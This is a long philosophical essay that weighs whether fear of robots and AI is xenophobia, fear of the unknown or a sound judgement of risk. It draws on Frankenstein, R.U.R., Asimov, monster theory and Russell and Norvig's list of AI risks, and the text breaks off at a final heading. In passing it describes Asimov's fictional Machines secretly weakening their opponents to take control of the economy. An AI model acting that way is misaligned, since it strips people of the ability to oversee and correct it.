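# Is the Fear of Created Beings Xenophobia, Fear of the Unknown, or a Judgement of Risk?

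## The claim, its terms and its premises

People have long told stories about artificial beings that turn on their makers. In Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818), a young scientist builds a living creature and abandons it, and it kills several of the people he loves. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", manufactured workers become conscious and overthrow their makers. In the *Terminator* films, which began in 1984, a military computer system starts a nuclear war when its operators try to shut it down. People have similar fears about real robots and AI systems, and critics and scientists disagree about the nature of these fears.

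One explanation is that people are hostile to outsiders and uneasy about the unknown, and they fear a talking machine because it is both foreign and unfamiliar. On this view, the fear has little to do with robots themselves. A writer in Overland, an Australian literary magazine, calls robots "one of the last acceptable Thems that an Us requires". The writer lists the usual complaints (they take our jobs, they are wired differently, they will turn on us if we give them too much freedom) and suggests replacing robots with another group.

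The claim is that the fear of created beings is only xenophobia or fear of the unknown. The rival view is that at least some of the fear is a judgement of risk that might be correct.

### The terms

A created being is an agent that people built, rather than one that was born. Frankenstein's creature is the standard example, and the term also covers robots and AI systems.

Xenophobia is fear of people, or hostility to them, because they are seen as outsiders. Shortly after midnight on 5 April 1918, a mob in Collinsville, Illinois, hanged Robert Prager, a German immigrant. The president of the miners' union had apparently accused him of spying, which he denied. *The Origins of Prejudice* (Anderson, Coures and colleagues) retells the case and quotes a historian's verdict that the men killed Prager because he was German and because they feared being called disloyal. The alleged spying gave the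 mob a danger to point to. Xenophobia often comes with a claim about what the outsider will do, which makes it hard to distinguish from a judgement of risk.

*Manifestations of Xenophobia in AI Systems* (Tomasev, Leader Maynard and Gabriel, 2022) defines xenophobia more narrowly, as penalising people for their perceived foreignness, meaning a supposed lack of full membership in the civic community. It differs from racism, since a xenophobe may target immigrants who do not look racially distinct, or treat a fellow citizen as foreign because of an accent or a name. This definition is about people, so calling the fear of a robot xenophobic stretches it, and the stretch is significant because a robot's lack of citizenship is a fact. The paper also notes that every state treats citizens and non-citizens differently, and that a framework which counted all such differences as xenophobic would persuade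 few people. Similarly, a rule that bars robots from voting is not, by itself, evidence that anybody fears them.

Fear of the unknown is fear that comes from a lack of familiarity or information rather than from a known harm. A passenger has this kind of fear if they grip the seat on their first ride in a driverless taxi but are reading a newspaper by their tenth.

Risk assessment is a judgement of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and evidence can change it. A safety engineer puts a cage around a welding robot because the arm cannot detect a person and could break someone's skull. When the factory installs an arm that reliably stops before it can hurt anyone, she takes the cage down.

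### What "nothing more than" can mean

The phrase "nothing more than" combines two claims. The first is about causes, that hostility to outsiders and unfamiliarity produce all of the fear. The second is about justification, that people have no good reason for the fear and should set it aside.

People can fear something dangerous for a bad reason, or have good reasons to fear something safe. Suppose a man fears a car and refuses to buy it because the dealer is foreign. His reason is a bad one, but the brakes may still be worn through. In the opposite case, an engineer who trusts a faulty test report can have excellent reasons to fear a sound bridge.

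People who call the fear of robots xenophobic usually want to conclude that it is unjustified. Their evidence, mostly from stories and psychology, is about what causes the fear, so they need a further argument to show that it is unjustified.

### The argument in four steps

The most natural version of that argument goes as follows.

1. Stories give created beings the marks of outsiders.
2. Those marks, or mere unfamiliarity, produce the fear of created beings.
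3. A fear produced in this way does not respond to facts about the technology.
4. So the fear is poor evidence that created beings are dangerous.

Anyone can check step 1, a claim about books and films, by reading and watching them. Step 2 is a claim about psychology and does not follow from step 1. A novelist can give a robot an odd way of talking and a servant's job, but readers may fear it because it is strong and has a gun. Supporting step 2 would require evidence about people, such as experiments that keep a machine's behaviour fixed and vary only how foreign it seems.

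Step 2 also contains an "or" that causes trouble. If unfamiliarity alone is enough to produce the fear, the outsider's marks are irrelevant and the argument doesn't need step 1. Hostility to outsiders is notoriously stubborn, so xenophobia could support step 3, but fear of the unknown seems to count against it. The taxi passenger calmed down once she had seen what the car did, which looks like a response to facts. A defender could answer that nobody can try out a technology that does not exist yet, so the fear has nothing to respond to. That seems right, but it shows only that the fear is uninformed, not that it ignores information.

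The move from step 3 to step 4 looks sound. If people would fear robots just as much whether or not robots were dangerous, then their fear does not help anyone find out which is the case. A smoke alarm that rings all day is no evidence of a fire. It is no evidence against a fire either, and nothing in the first three steps would take anyone to the conclusion that created beings are safe. (Philosophers call this sort of reasoning a debunking argument: it attacks a belief by way of a cause that has no connection with the belief's truth.)

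It also matters whose fear the argument is about. It might hold for a cinema audience and fail for an engineer who has read the accident reports. The economist Robin Hanson uses a version of it against people who worry about advanced AI. He accuses them of "othering", which means marking out a group as different in order to treat it with suspicion, exclusion or domination. Popular Science's *Robots Are Evil* treats the killer robot as a myth that science fiction created and spread. It was prompted by a newspaper article in which the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that creating AI might be the last great event in human history. Hawking's article was not fiction, so a critic who wants to use step 1 against him has to show that he got the worry from stories, or that his readers believed him because of them.

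### Allport's test

The argument depends mostly on step 3, and the social psychologist Gordon Allport proposed a way to check such claims. In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), which Anderson and colleagues quote at length, Allport begins by defining prejudice as "thinking ill of others without sufficient warrant", but finds this too brief. Everybody judges ahead of the evidence, and Allport admits that it is hard to say how much fact a judgement requires. He also expects prejudiced people to insist that they have plenty of evidence. He therefore considers how people respond to new evidence: "Prejudgments become prejudices only if they are not reversible when exposed to new knowledge." People can discuss and drop an ordinary misconception, but they resist evidence against a prejudice and tend to get emotional when someone challenges it.

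Take a nurse who fears that her hospital's new lifting robot will drop patients. To apply the test, one sets aside where she got the idea, which may well have been a film, and shows her the ward's records. Suppose that in a year the robot has dropped nobody and the human staff, doing the same number of lifts, have dropped three people. If she says that she was wrong, she had made a prejudgement. If she says that the records are false, then that the robot is cold to the touch, then that it just should not be there, she is prejudiced in Allport's sense. (The shifting is what gives her away. Patients may really mind cold hands.)

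A machine can, it seems, be the object of a prejudice, because Allport's broader definition covers feelings towards "a person or thing". The definition also covers favourable feelings, so a purchasing manager who is sure that the robot is safe, and who dismisses a report that it dropped someone, fails the test as badly as the nurse would.

Allport's test measures how a person holds a fear. The nurse might listen carefully and still be wrong about that model of robot, or refuse to listen and be right by luck. So the test is relevant to step 3, but it doesn't settle whether the robot is dangerous.

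The test is also harder to apply where evidence is scarce. Lifting robots have track records, but an AI system more capable than any that exists has none, and good behaviour by weaker systems may be a poor guide to how it would behave. Someone who stays worried despite a clean record may be stubborn, or may have noticed that the record is about a different machine. We can still reasonably ask her what would change her mind. It counts in her favour if she can name an observation or a design that would, but she fails the test if she answers that nothing would.

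Stanley Gaines and Edward Reed objected in 1995 that Allport traces prejudice to faults of perception and reasoning, and so understates what people gain from it. People could also gain something from the fear of created beings. A translator who expects to lose his income to a machine has a motive for calling the machine dangerous, and safety data will not remove that motive.

### Asimov's Frankenstein complex

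The best-known precursor of the claim is the "Frankenstein complex", Isaac Asimov's name for the fear that a made being will turn on its maker. Asimov, an American biochemist and science-fiction writer, disliked the stock plot in which somebody builds a robot and then has to destroy it before it harms people. *Do we need Asimov's Laws?* (Barthelmess and Furbach, 2014) recounts how he explained this dislike in the introduction to a 1964 book. His own robots obey three built-in laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two. Deseret News describes the First Law as Asimov's way to reduce a fear that would otherwise have kept people from welcoming robots.

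In Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), the fictional robot psychologist Susan Calvin complains that the young reporter interviewing her sees a robot as only gears and metal. She tells him, "you haven't worked with them, so you don't know them". This is the appeal to unfamiliarity from step 2, and Calvin suggests that getting to know robots would correct his attitude.

The term first appeared in "Little Lost Robot", published in March 1947, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Robots*, which also calls the story Asimov's first about a sinister robot. A research station has acquired robots with a shortened First Law: they may not injure a human being, but they may stand by while one comes to harm. One goes missing, and the staff must find it quietly because the public is already so afraid of robots that news of the alteration would cause an outcry. The cause of the public's fear is doubtful,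 since people have never heard of the altered robot, but that robot is a real hazard.

Asimov defended robots by arguing that they are artifacts like any others, and that people routinely build safety into artifacts. Knives have hilts, stairs have banisters, and pressure cookers have safety valves. Barthelmess and Furbach reply that the Laws imply that robots are dangerous in general, since the maker has to install them to protect himself. The reply seems correct, because people add safety features only to things that can cause harm. Asimov could have accepted it and still rejected the ideas he opposed, which were that building a robot is a sacrilege and that its danger differs in kind from a knife's.

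Asimov also wrote about a takeover in "The Evitable Conflict", one of the stories in *I, Robot*. The Machines that run the world economy quietly weaken their political opponents because they reason that humans are safest with the Machines in charge. Calvin finds this wonderful. The head of the world government finds it horrible because he objects to losing control. Unfamiliarity would be a strange explanation for his reaction, since he works with the Machines and had trusted them until then.

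Asimov presented his Laws as an answer to the complex, but The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction finds "little evidence" of it in the robot stories published around September 1940, when his first robot story appeared. Hostile robots had featured in the magazines a few years earlier. In "Automaton" (1931) the robot desires its inventor's daughter and has to be destroyed, and in "Rex" (1934) the robot takes over the world. By the end of the decade, though, writers were creating robots who sacrificed themselves for others, and one who made an ideal wife. The Encyclopedia dates the return of suspicion to after 1945 and attributes it to the atom bomb. Most robot stories of the 1950s involve some conflict between robots and people, though suspicion eases again towards the end of that decade.

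This is a history of magazine fiction by well-read editors, not a count of stories, and it is weak evidence of what the general public felt in 1940. Still, the timing is a problem for step 3. Robots were hardly more familiar in 1939 than in 1931, and it is hard to see why a fixed hostility to outsiders would fade in those years and return after Hiroshima. Although the bomb was not evidence about robots, people saw from it what a powerful new technology could do, and the stories seem to have changed with it. A defender of the claim might answer that the Cold War began around the same time as the bomb and gave people new outsiders to fear.

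### Warnings from a textbook

Asimov was complaining about a plot, and warnings from people who work in AI are harder to explain in the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote the dominant university textbook on AI, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), a post from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, quotes the third edition's passage on whether an AI system poses a bigger risk than ordinary software. Russell and Norvig give three sources of risk. First, the system may misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile-defence system detects an attack that is not happening and launches a counterattack. Second, its designers may give it the wrong objective. A machine told to minimise human suffering could conclude that it should end the human race, since people will always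 find a way to suffer. Third, its learning may lead it to behave in ways nobody intended, which they consider the most serious case. None of these risks depends on the system having a face, an accent or a foreign origin.

Russell's warnings grew firmer over time. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) recalls that the textbook's closing section, "What If We Do Succeed?", reached no firm conclusions. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an IEEE Spectrum article adapted from that book, he answers the objection that superhuman AI is too far off to worry about. He argues that the right time to worry depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the harm is due, so nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. Yet in a Scientific American essay he also writes that he believes machines can learn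 enough about human values to pose no threat to humanity.

So Russell can say what would reassure him, as Allport's test requires, at least on paper. His estimate of the danger could still be wrong. Prager's killers could cite a charge of spying, and a worry expressed in terms of objectives and learning could also be a prejudice put in respectable language. Finding out requires checking whether machines do misjudge, pursue the wrong objective or change as they learn, and how much harm follows when they do.

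## Whether robots and monsters in stories stand for outsiders

Step 1 of the argument is that stories give created beings the marks of outsiders. Many literary critics hold the more general view that monsters of every kind represent people or behaviour that a society rejects. If they are right, robots may be just another example.

### Cohen's theses on monsters

The literary scholar Jeffrey Jerome Cohen set out the general view in his 1996 essay *Monster Culture (Seven Theses)*, where he proposed reading cultures through the monsters they produce. Two of the theses are about outsiders and boundaries.

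The fourth thesis is that the monster "dwells at the gates of difference". Billie Anderson (2023), in *The Monstrous Disability and the Disabled Monster*, explains this to mean that monsters give physical form to whatever a culture sees as different from itself, whether the difference is cultural, political, racial, economic or sexual. A culture that portrays a group as monsters can more easily justify driving out or killing its members. The fifth thesis is that the monster "polices the borders of the possible". People learn from monster stories what the limits of acceptable behaviour are, and that they risk becoming monstrous themselves if they cross them.

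Cohen gives examples of both ideas in a related essay, *The Use of Monsters and the Middle Ages*. In the Book of Numbers, the spies whom Moses sends into Canaan report seeing giants who made them feel like locusts. Cohen argues that describing the inhabitants as monsters made exterminating them look heroic. Geoffrey of Monmouth later rewrote the passage for Britain, with exiled Trojans in place of the Israelites. Americans who wanted to expand westward similarly described Native Americans as savages. Monsters could also police borders, and Cohen mentions a suggestion that merchants drew them at the edges of maps to keep competitors away from their trade routes. More often, he finds, the monster warns against sex between races. Medieval writers explained giants as the children of forbidden unions, either between the descendants of Seth and those of Cain or between women and devils.

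The examples of conquest are persuasive because a historian can find out who wanted whose land without relying on the monsters in the stories. A critic who says that robots stand for outsiders should likewise be able to say which outsiders, and show that the author or the audience had them in mind.

Cohen calls his theses "breakable postulates", but the fourth is hard to disprove as it stands. If any kind of difference counts, every monster qualifies, since nobody would call a creature a monster if it were just like everyone else. A critic can make the thesis testable by first naming the group the monster is supposed to stand for. It would then count against the thesis if the monster lacked the traits people attributed to that group, or if monsters of this kind were most popular when hardly anyone was worried about the group. It would count against the fifth thesis if monsters attacked obedient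 people as often as they attacked those who broke the rules.

Even in Cohen's own examples, the monster is not always an outsider. Grendel, who attacks the king's hall in the Old English poem *Beowulf*, does not understand the rules of the warriors he kills. But Cohen also reads him as what one of those warriors could become by rejecting the rules, in which case the audience fears one of its own members.

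Anthropologists have had a similar problem with vague claims about monsters. Mary Douglas argued that animals take on symbolic importance when they don't fit a culture's categories, and other scholars extended the idea to monsters. Morin and Sobchuk (2023), in *Why Monsters Are Dangerous*, object that nobody specified how odd an animal has to be to count as a misfit. Dolphins live like fish and hippos have bare skin like people, but neither upsets anyone's categories. Medieval theologians who believed in outlandish monsters calmly found a place for them in God's creation. Morin and Sobchuk suspect that the idea succeeded partly because it is vague, and they say that its vagueness also makes it hard to evaluate.

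Morin and Sobchuk also discuss another explanation: people's ancestors had to notice predators to survive, so dangerous features hold our attention and storytellers give them to imaginary animals. If so, an audience might fear the Terminator because it is strong, armed and relentless, and its foreignness might contribute nothing. Morin and Sobchuk think that each explanation covers something the other misses, and they try to combine them, since monsters tend to be both odd and dangerous. Someone who defends step 1 would still need to show that the oddness causes some of the fear.

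Robots also differ from the monsters that Cohen studied. He says that medieval monsters usually live at the edge of civilisation, come from a distant past, have huge appetites, kill without order and have perverse sexual desires. A typical fictional robot comes out of a factory or a laboratory, is newer than the people around it and does not eat. When robots kill, they are often very well organised. An anthropologist had already considered the remaining trait, sexual desire, in the case of robots.

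### The robot and the alien

In *The Artificial Alien* (1983), Morton Klass, who taught anthropology at Barnard College, compares the robot of science fiction with "the alien", by which he means a person whom a society regards as not one of us and not truly human. Writers had changed their idea of the robot several times before anyone had met one, and Klass thought these changes could reveal what people found attractive or frightening about the idea alone.

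People may scorn and fear outsiders at the same time, or find them desirable but refuse to marry them. Klass asked whether robots get the same treatment that outsiders get in Europe and in societies derived from it.

Klass found that writers at first portrayed robots as alien and threatening, but almost never as a sexual threat, which he considers the most threatening thing about aliens in Western eyes. He traces the belief that aliens want to carry off "our" women from Herodotus, who reported that the wars between Greeks and Persians began with kidnappings, to the science-fiction magazines of the mid-twentieth century. Many of their covers showed tentacled monsters carrying off half-naked women. Some showed robots doing the same, but Klass thinks these were much rarer and guesses that they may not have sold as well.

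Klass rejects the obvious explanation, that a machine has no sexual organs, because this sort of problem has never stopped storytellers. The dragon that St George killed wanted only young virgins, and viewers understand King Kong's interest in Fay Wray as sexual. Yet Frankenstein's creature is lonely but does not look for a human lover, and the robots in *R.U.R.* kill people without sexually assaulting them. In Lester del Rey's "Helen O'Loy" (1938), a man falls in love with a female robot, who loves him back. Readers often call the story a classic, but Klass says that nobody imitated it.

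Klass finds that the danger is mainly economic, in that robots may take people's jobs and make them superfluous. He also finds a theological worry that a society may damage its soul by making robots. Writers responded to the economic danger by making the robot a permanent servant. In Clifford Simak's *City* (1952), one robot serves people for thousands of years, sometimes as a nurse or a teacher, but always as a servant. Klass notes that a fictional robot may be a servant but apparently never an employee.

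Some of this supports the xenophobia reading. Nobody hires or marries the robot, and Klass says its owners feel something like the affection people have for a permanent underling or a pet. Subordinated human groups have often been in that position. People also make the same complaint about jobs when they talk about immigrants.

The missing sexual threat counts against reading robots as stand-ins for outsiders. If writers had put robots in the place of human outsiders, we would expect the most prominent fear about outsiders to carry over. The economic fear is weaker evidence of xenophobia than it looks, because real machines do replace workers. Power looms took work from handloom weavers, who could resent the looms without thinking of them as foreigners. Robots in stories share the economic threat with aliens but mostly lack the sexual threat. Since real machines pose only the first of these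 threats, this is roughly what we would expect if the writers were thinking about machines.

Hostility to outsiders may take several forms, and contempt for a class of servants may not involve sexual fear. But a critic who defends the reading this way has to say beforehand which form to look for. Otherwise a sexual threat in the story would count as evidence for the reading, while the absence of one would not count against it.

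Klass, a well-read anthropologist, based his comparison on his impression of the stories and did not count them. It has exceptions, such as the robot in "Automaton" (1931) that desires its inventor's daughter. He was also writing just before the first *Terminator* film, and concluded that people showed no horror of robots and little trepidation. If he was right, there was little fear of robots in 1983 for xenophobia to explain.

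In a footnote, Klass makes an exception for androids, created beings that can pass as human, which he says can easily become a sexual threat. The literary scholar Roslynn Haynes describes a good example from the film *Metropolis* (1927) in Literary Hub's *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over*. The inventor Rotwang makes a machine look like Maria, a good woman who tries to calm a workers' rebellion. The false Maria performs an erotic dance in a brothel and sets out to destroy the workers, and the rebels burn her at the stake like a witch.

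The sexual fear seems to return when the created being looks human. The xenophobia reading fits androids better than metal robots, because the fear of an android resembles the fear of a spy or an infiltrator. People also have a practical reason to worry about androids, since they cannot take precautions against something they do not recognise.

### A servant's revolt

The word "robot" suggests another reading. Haynes explains that it comes from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour, which is related to a word for slave. On this reading, the fear is masters' fear of what their servants might do to them.

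In *R.U.R.*, a physiologist called Rossum discovers a substance that behaves like living matter. He uses it to make artificial people because he wants to prove that God is no longer necessary. His nephew wants to make money from the discovery, so he simplifies the design and leaves out the emotions. The resulting robots are flesh and blood and look like people. Domin, who manages the robot factory, says they are mechanically more perfect than human beings and enormously intelligent but have no soul. He hopes they will do all the work and leave people free to perfect themselves. Instead the robots revolt and kill everyone except one man, whom they spare so that he can rediscover the lost formula.

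In *The truth is no stranger than fiction when it comes to robots*, the anthropologist Kathleen Richardson (2013) says that Čapek wanted a character who could reflect the dehumanisation of society, its obsession with production, and a celebration of technical progress that often ended in the horror of the battlefield. She calls the robot a political character, "a revolutionary even". She does not quote Čapek, but other readers have come to similar conclusions. Klass thinks that "universal" is the important word in the play's full title, *Rossum's Universal Robots*, because the robots can do any industrial job and so can replace any worker. He compares the play with Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which a society engineers human beings to suit the assembly line.

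Richardson also calls the robot a kind of "other", since it looks human but has no feelings. The servant and xenophobia readings can therefore overlap, as they would in a society whose slaves were foreigners. But they explain the fear differently. A xenophobe fears strangers who have done no harm and have no reason to do any. In *R.U.R.*, the owners exploit their workers, so even an audience with no prejudice against the workers can see why they might revolt.

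The two readings also make different predictions. If stories about robots are about servants, the robots should become dangerous when people mistreat them, and a robot with nothing to resent should be safe. If the stories are about outsiders, how people treat the robots should matter much less, because even well-treated robots would still be outsiders.

H. P. Lovecraft's shoggoths, living tools that rise against their makers, also fit the servant reading well, but other stories do not. In the Italian film *The Mechanical Man* (1921), which Haynes also discusses, a scientist loses control of his robot to a criminal gang, which uses it to commit crimes. The robot has no grievance and does not revolt. The false Maria is not avenging herself on a cruel owner either, and Asimov's Machines take over the world economy because they think this will make people safer. The servant reading is wrong about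 these stories, but we can tell that it is wrong, which is an advantage over a reading that treats any kind of difference as a sign of an outsider.

In Eando Binder's "I, Robot" (1939), the robot Adam Link wants to serve a human master. When his creator dies in an accident, people blame Adam, and armed men try to destroy him. He retaliates at first, but then he finds a copy of *Frankenstein*, understands why people fear him, and gives up the idea of revenge. Adam has the marks of an outsider, and the men in the story fear him for them, but Binder wants the reader to take Adam's side. A writer can therefore give a robot these marks without making the audience afraid of it, so getting from step 1 to step 2 requires further evidence. Binder was also suggesting that the fear of robots is a prejudice. Asimov, who later complained of a "Frankenstein complex", said that the story had caught his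 attention two months before he began his own robot series.

A character in Robert Heinlein's novel *Friday* (1982) recalls charming old stories in which robots have a built-in rule against harming people, and asks how anyone could do this in practice. What would make a self-aware, intelligent being that is not human loyal to human beings? This reminds Klass of Čapek, because the robot would be a servant whose loyalty nobody can guarantee. The question need not be xenophobic, though the word "human" could suggest that only humans can be loyal. An engineer could ask it without any hostility, and a design that reliably worked would answer it.

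### A projection of ourselves

Another possibility is that people see themselves in robots and dislike what they see. *Freud, Frankenstein and our fear of robots* (Szollosy, 2016) defends this view with the psychoanalytic idea of projection. For example, a man who cannot accept his own violent wishes stops seeing them as his own and attributes them to somebody else. He can then think of himself as good, but the other person seems violent and appears to be persecuting him. Szollosy says that scapegoating works the same way, when people with violent wishes say that another group is violent and is out to get them.

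He thinks people do the same with robots. They worry that science, industry and rational planning have made them cold and mechanical, and imagine these qualities in a machine that comes to destroy them. He connects *R.U.R.* with the anxieties of its time, including those about mass industrialisation and the mechanised killing of the First World War. His account fits particularly well with Haynes's reading of the play, in which the scientists at the Rossum factory are almost impossible to tell apart from one another or from the robots.

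Szollosy's clearest example is Rick Deckard, the bounty hunter in Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968). Deckard is a loner who kills for a living, and he thinks of the androids he hunts as solitary predators. The narrator says he liked to think of them that way because "it made his job palatable". Dick evidently had something like projection in mind, so the text supports Szollosy's reading here.

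Other parts of his evidence are weaker. He points out that a superior AI system would have little reason to exterminate humanity with two-legged robots carrying guns, yet films keep showing them. He says they look like us because they are us. Films may also use human-shaped robots because human actors can play them and audiences find a human shape easy to follow. Čapek's robots looked human on stage partly because actors played them.

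It is hard to see what could refute Szollosy's account. He lists other things the fear could represent, including death, a loss of individuality, an unresponsive mother and a son who returns to destroy his parents, and says his explanation covers many of them. He says robots stand for both cold reason and irrational violence, so a calculating robot and a raging one would both confirm his account. A kind robot would not be a counterexample either, because he notes that people sometimes project their good qualities too.

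A more definite version would make a claim about individuals. If projection causes the fear, people who deny their own aggression, or who feel that their work has made them mechanical, should see more hostility in robots than other people do. A psychologist could measure these feelings and the perceived hostility separately and look for a connection. If there were none, or if fear depended mostly on what people had been told about the machine, this version would be false. Szollosy offers interpretations of films, novels and headlines, which can't settle the matter.

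Projection and xenophobia also overlap as explanations. Szollosy uses projection to explain racism, and Cohen writes that stories about monstrous foreigners contain a suspicion that the otherness comes from "us". Both readings could be true of the same robot, but they would lead to different practical advice. Getting to know some robots might help people who fear them because they seem foreign, but it would not address the cause if people fear what factories and offices have done to them.

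Sometimes a robot's violence is human violence in a more literal sense. In *The Mechanical Man*, a gang uses the robot as a weapon, so an audience that fears it is recognizing that people control it, not projecting anything onto the machine.

### What the stories are evidence of

*R.U.R.* fits all of these readings, so it gives us no reason to choose one of them. Its robots are soulless and not quite human, they are exploited as servants, and they resemble their makers. A better test would be to collect robot stories from several decades and ask readers who do not know what is being tested to record how foreign each robot seems, how its owners treat it, how much it resembles its maker, and whether it does any harm. It would count against the xenophobia reading if robots that seemed foreign did harm no more often than the rest, and against the servant reading if the same were true of mistreated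 robots.

Without such a count, critics can easily reach different conclusions from different examples. Haynes says that fictional robots, with few exceptions, threaten humanity, whereas Klass sees growing affection for them. Step 1 does seem true of many stories. Writers often describe created beings as not quite human and give them a low place in society. But the stories also contain jealous inventors, criminal gangs, exploitative factory owners and faulty plans, and an audience might fear any of these.

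The stories are better evidence of their writers' concerns than of their audiences' fears. People may enjoy being frightened when they know the film will soon end. Cohen mentions a survey in which couples who had seen a horror film were more likely to report a good date than couples who had seen a romantic one. Someone who loves the *Terminator* films may be happy to own a robot vacuum cleaner. Szollosy himself thinks the public is probably not afraid of the robots in university laboratories.

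A fear can be justified even when a monster represents it. GW Today's *Vampires, Werewolves and Ogres* quotes the preface to the book that contains Cohen's theses, where he traces the fascination with monsters partly to a wish to tame "that which threatens". The threat may be real. Anderson gives Godzilla as an example of a monster that stands for nuclear testing, and the radioactive fallout from nuclear tests was dangerous.

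Szollosy quotes newspaper headlines that use the same monster, the Terminator, to describe very different devices. The *Daily Mail* used "Terminator-style" for robots that could decide whom to kill, and also for a bionic ear. The *Telegraph* called a man's prosthetic limb "terminator-like". A reader who came to fear the ear because of the headline would have been misled by a film. Fear of the robots would come from the same film, but it would have some basis, because a machine that decides whom to kill is dangerous if it decides badly. Readers would have to find out what the devices do to tell these cases apart.

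## Frankenstein as a test of both explanations

Shelley's *Frankenstein; Or, The Modern Prometheus* contains both prejudice and danger. People attack the creature because of his looks, and he later murders a child. A reader can compare, at any point in the story, what people believe about the creature with what he has done so far.

Victor Frankenstein, a student from Geneva, makes the creature in Ingolstadt, cannot bear the sight of him and abandons him. The creature survives in the woods, learns to speak and read by spying on a family, and kills Victor's young brother William. He then finds Victor in the Alps, tells his story and asks for a female companion. Victor agrees and starts making her on a remote island in Orkney, but destroys the body before finishing it. In revenge the creature kills Victor's closest friend, Henry Clerval, and then Elizabeth, whom Victor has just married.

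### The evidence for prejudice

An old shepherd is the first person to meet the creature after Victor, and he shrieks and runs out of his hut. In the next village, the creature steps inside a cottage, tempted by the milk and cheese in the windows. Children scream, a woman faints, and people throw stones until he escapes, though he has not hurt anybody at this point.

The creature hides in a hovel next to the De Lacy family's cottage and watches them for months through a crack in the wall. He concludes that his ugliness frightens people but his voice would not, so he waits until the blind father is alone. De Lacy invites him in, tells him he sounds sincere, and offers to help. Then the younger people come home. Agatha faints, Safie runs away, and Felix drags the creature from the old man's knees and beats him with a stick. The creature could have torn Felix apart, but he leaves.

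This is close to the experiment that step 2 of the argument needs, in which the behaviour stays the same and only the appearance varies. Only De Lacy, who cannot see the creature, treats him well. But the comparison isn't clean, because De Lacy has had a quiet conversation with his visitor, whereas Felix walks in to find a giant clinging to his father just as the old man cries out. De Lacy also believes he is talking to a human, so we never learn whether he would have welcomed a created being.

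The De Lacys do not seem to mind foreigners. They are French exiles living among people who speak a different language, and the household becomes happier when Safie, an Arabian, joins it. De Lacy asks the creature whether he is French, learns that he is not, and still offers help. If xenophobia means penalising people for their foreignness, this family is not xenophobic. They are prejudiced against the creature's face and body, which looks more like disgust than hostility to outsiders.

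Later the creature pulls a drowning girl out of a river. A man snatches her from him and, when the creature follows, shoots him in the shoulder. The creature then vows revenge on all humanity. The man had seen a giant bending over an unconscious girl, and someone without prejudice could have misread that scene.

Near Geneva the creature sees a small boy, William, and hopes that he is too young to have learned a horror of deformity. The creature grabs him, meaning to bring him up as a friend, and William screams that his captor is an ogre who wants to eat him. William presumably knows about ogres from stories, which fits the argument that people learn this fear from stories. He has a prejudice about monsters and is wrong about being eaten, but he is right to be afraid of this one. A stranger is holding him by force, tells him that he will never see his father again, and strangles him on learning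 his surname.

The creature blames his violence on the way people have treated him: "misery made me a fiend". The order of events mostly supports him. He did not hit Felix back, he burned the cottage only after the family had fled, and afterwards he still rescued the girl. He killed nobody until after the man had shot him. But he is a murderer pleading with the only man who can give him what he wants, and Victor has to take his word for most of the story.

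### The creature as a stand-in for real people

Shelley did give the creature some marks of an outsider. Robert Walton, the explorer whose letters frame the novel, first sees him far off on the Arctic ice and takes him for "a savage inhabitant of some undiscovered island", unlike Victor, whom he recognises as a European.

The historian H. L. Malchow linked the creature to a more specific group, Black people, in his 1993 article *Frankenstein's Monster and Images of Race in Nineteenth-Century Britain*. *frankenstein and race* quotes his argument that ideas about racial difference hardened around the turn of the century, and that Shelley's description of the creature "suggests the standard description of the black man" in writing about the West Indies and West Africa. The creature resembles that description in its great size and strength. *Slavery and Race in Frankenstein* adds that Mary and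 Percy Shelley were abolitionists but shared some of the racial assumptions of their time, and that Mary hinted at another powerful, vengeful race threatening Europeans.

A resemblance is fairly weak evidence of what Shelley intended. The creature's size has another explanation in the plot, where Victor makes him large because small parts are slow to work with. There is much better evidence that at least one of her early readers made the connection.

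On 16 March 1824 George Canning, the Foreign Secretary, explained the government's policy on West Indian slavery to the House of Commons. Starting in Trinidad, the government would ban the whipping of women, stop drivers from carrying whips into the fields, and let enslaved people buy their own freedom, but it would not simply free them. Canning said that an enslaved man had adult strength "but the intellect only of a child". He compared freeing him suddenly to making the creature in *Frankenstein*, whose maker gives him a giant's muscles but no sense of right and wrong, and then "recoils from the monster which he has made".

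The abolitionist Thomas Fowell Buxton, whom Canning was answering, had just interrupted to point out that he proposed to free only the children of the people then enslaved. Canning replied that he was happy to hear it, but still used the monster to argue against a proposal that Buxton had disowned.

Canning also changed the story. Shelley's creature reads, argues with Victor at length and is tormented by guilt. He becomes violent after people reject him. In Canning's version, the creature is flawed from the start, so the danger comes from letting him loose. An abolitionist could have used Shelley's plot to argue that those who fear a revolt should stop giving people cause for one.

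Canning's own speech contained evidence against his claim about intellect. He mentioned that courts in Dominica, Grenada and St Vincent already accepted testimony from enslaved people under certain conditions. He then asked MPs to remember the "indelible difference of colour" that set West Indian slavery apart from other kinds. His fear of violence had more basis. Thousands of enslaved people had risen in Demerara the year before, in what he called "unfortunate occurrences". But they had rebelled against slavery, which Canning was proposing to prolong.

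Canning's speech shows that a story about a created being can encourage fear of real people. He took a monster that his audience already found frightening and used it to make them afraid of emancipation. The speech does not show that readers feared the creature because he reminded them of Black people, since the comparison would have been useless if the monster had not been frightening for some other reason.

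Other writers used the monster against groups who were hardly foreign. Crossref-it.info's *Images of the monster* summarises Chris Baldick's book *In Frankenstein's Shadow* (1987), which found that in the nineteenth century the monster could represent the crowds of the French Revolution, the English working classes, Irish nationalists, trade unions and even the inhabitants of Birmingham. These groups threatened the existing political order, or seemed to. Because the monster has a maker, writers can also use the story to ask what the maker did to him. An essay in The Common Reader, whose author also wrote the book *Black Frankenstein*, argues that the story has given people a way to turn the idea of Black monstrosity against itself, and discusses the comedian and activist Dick Gregory as an example.

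### What Victor knows and what he assumes

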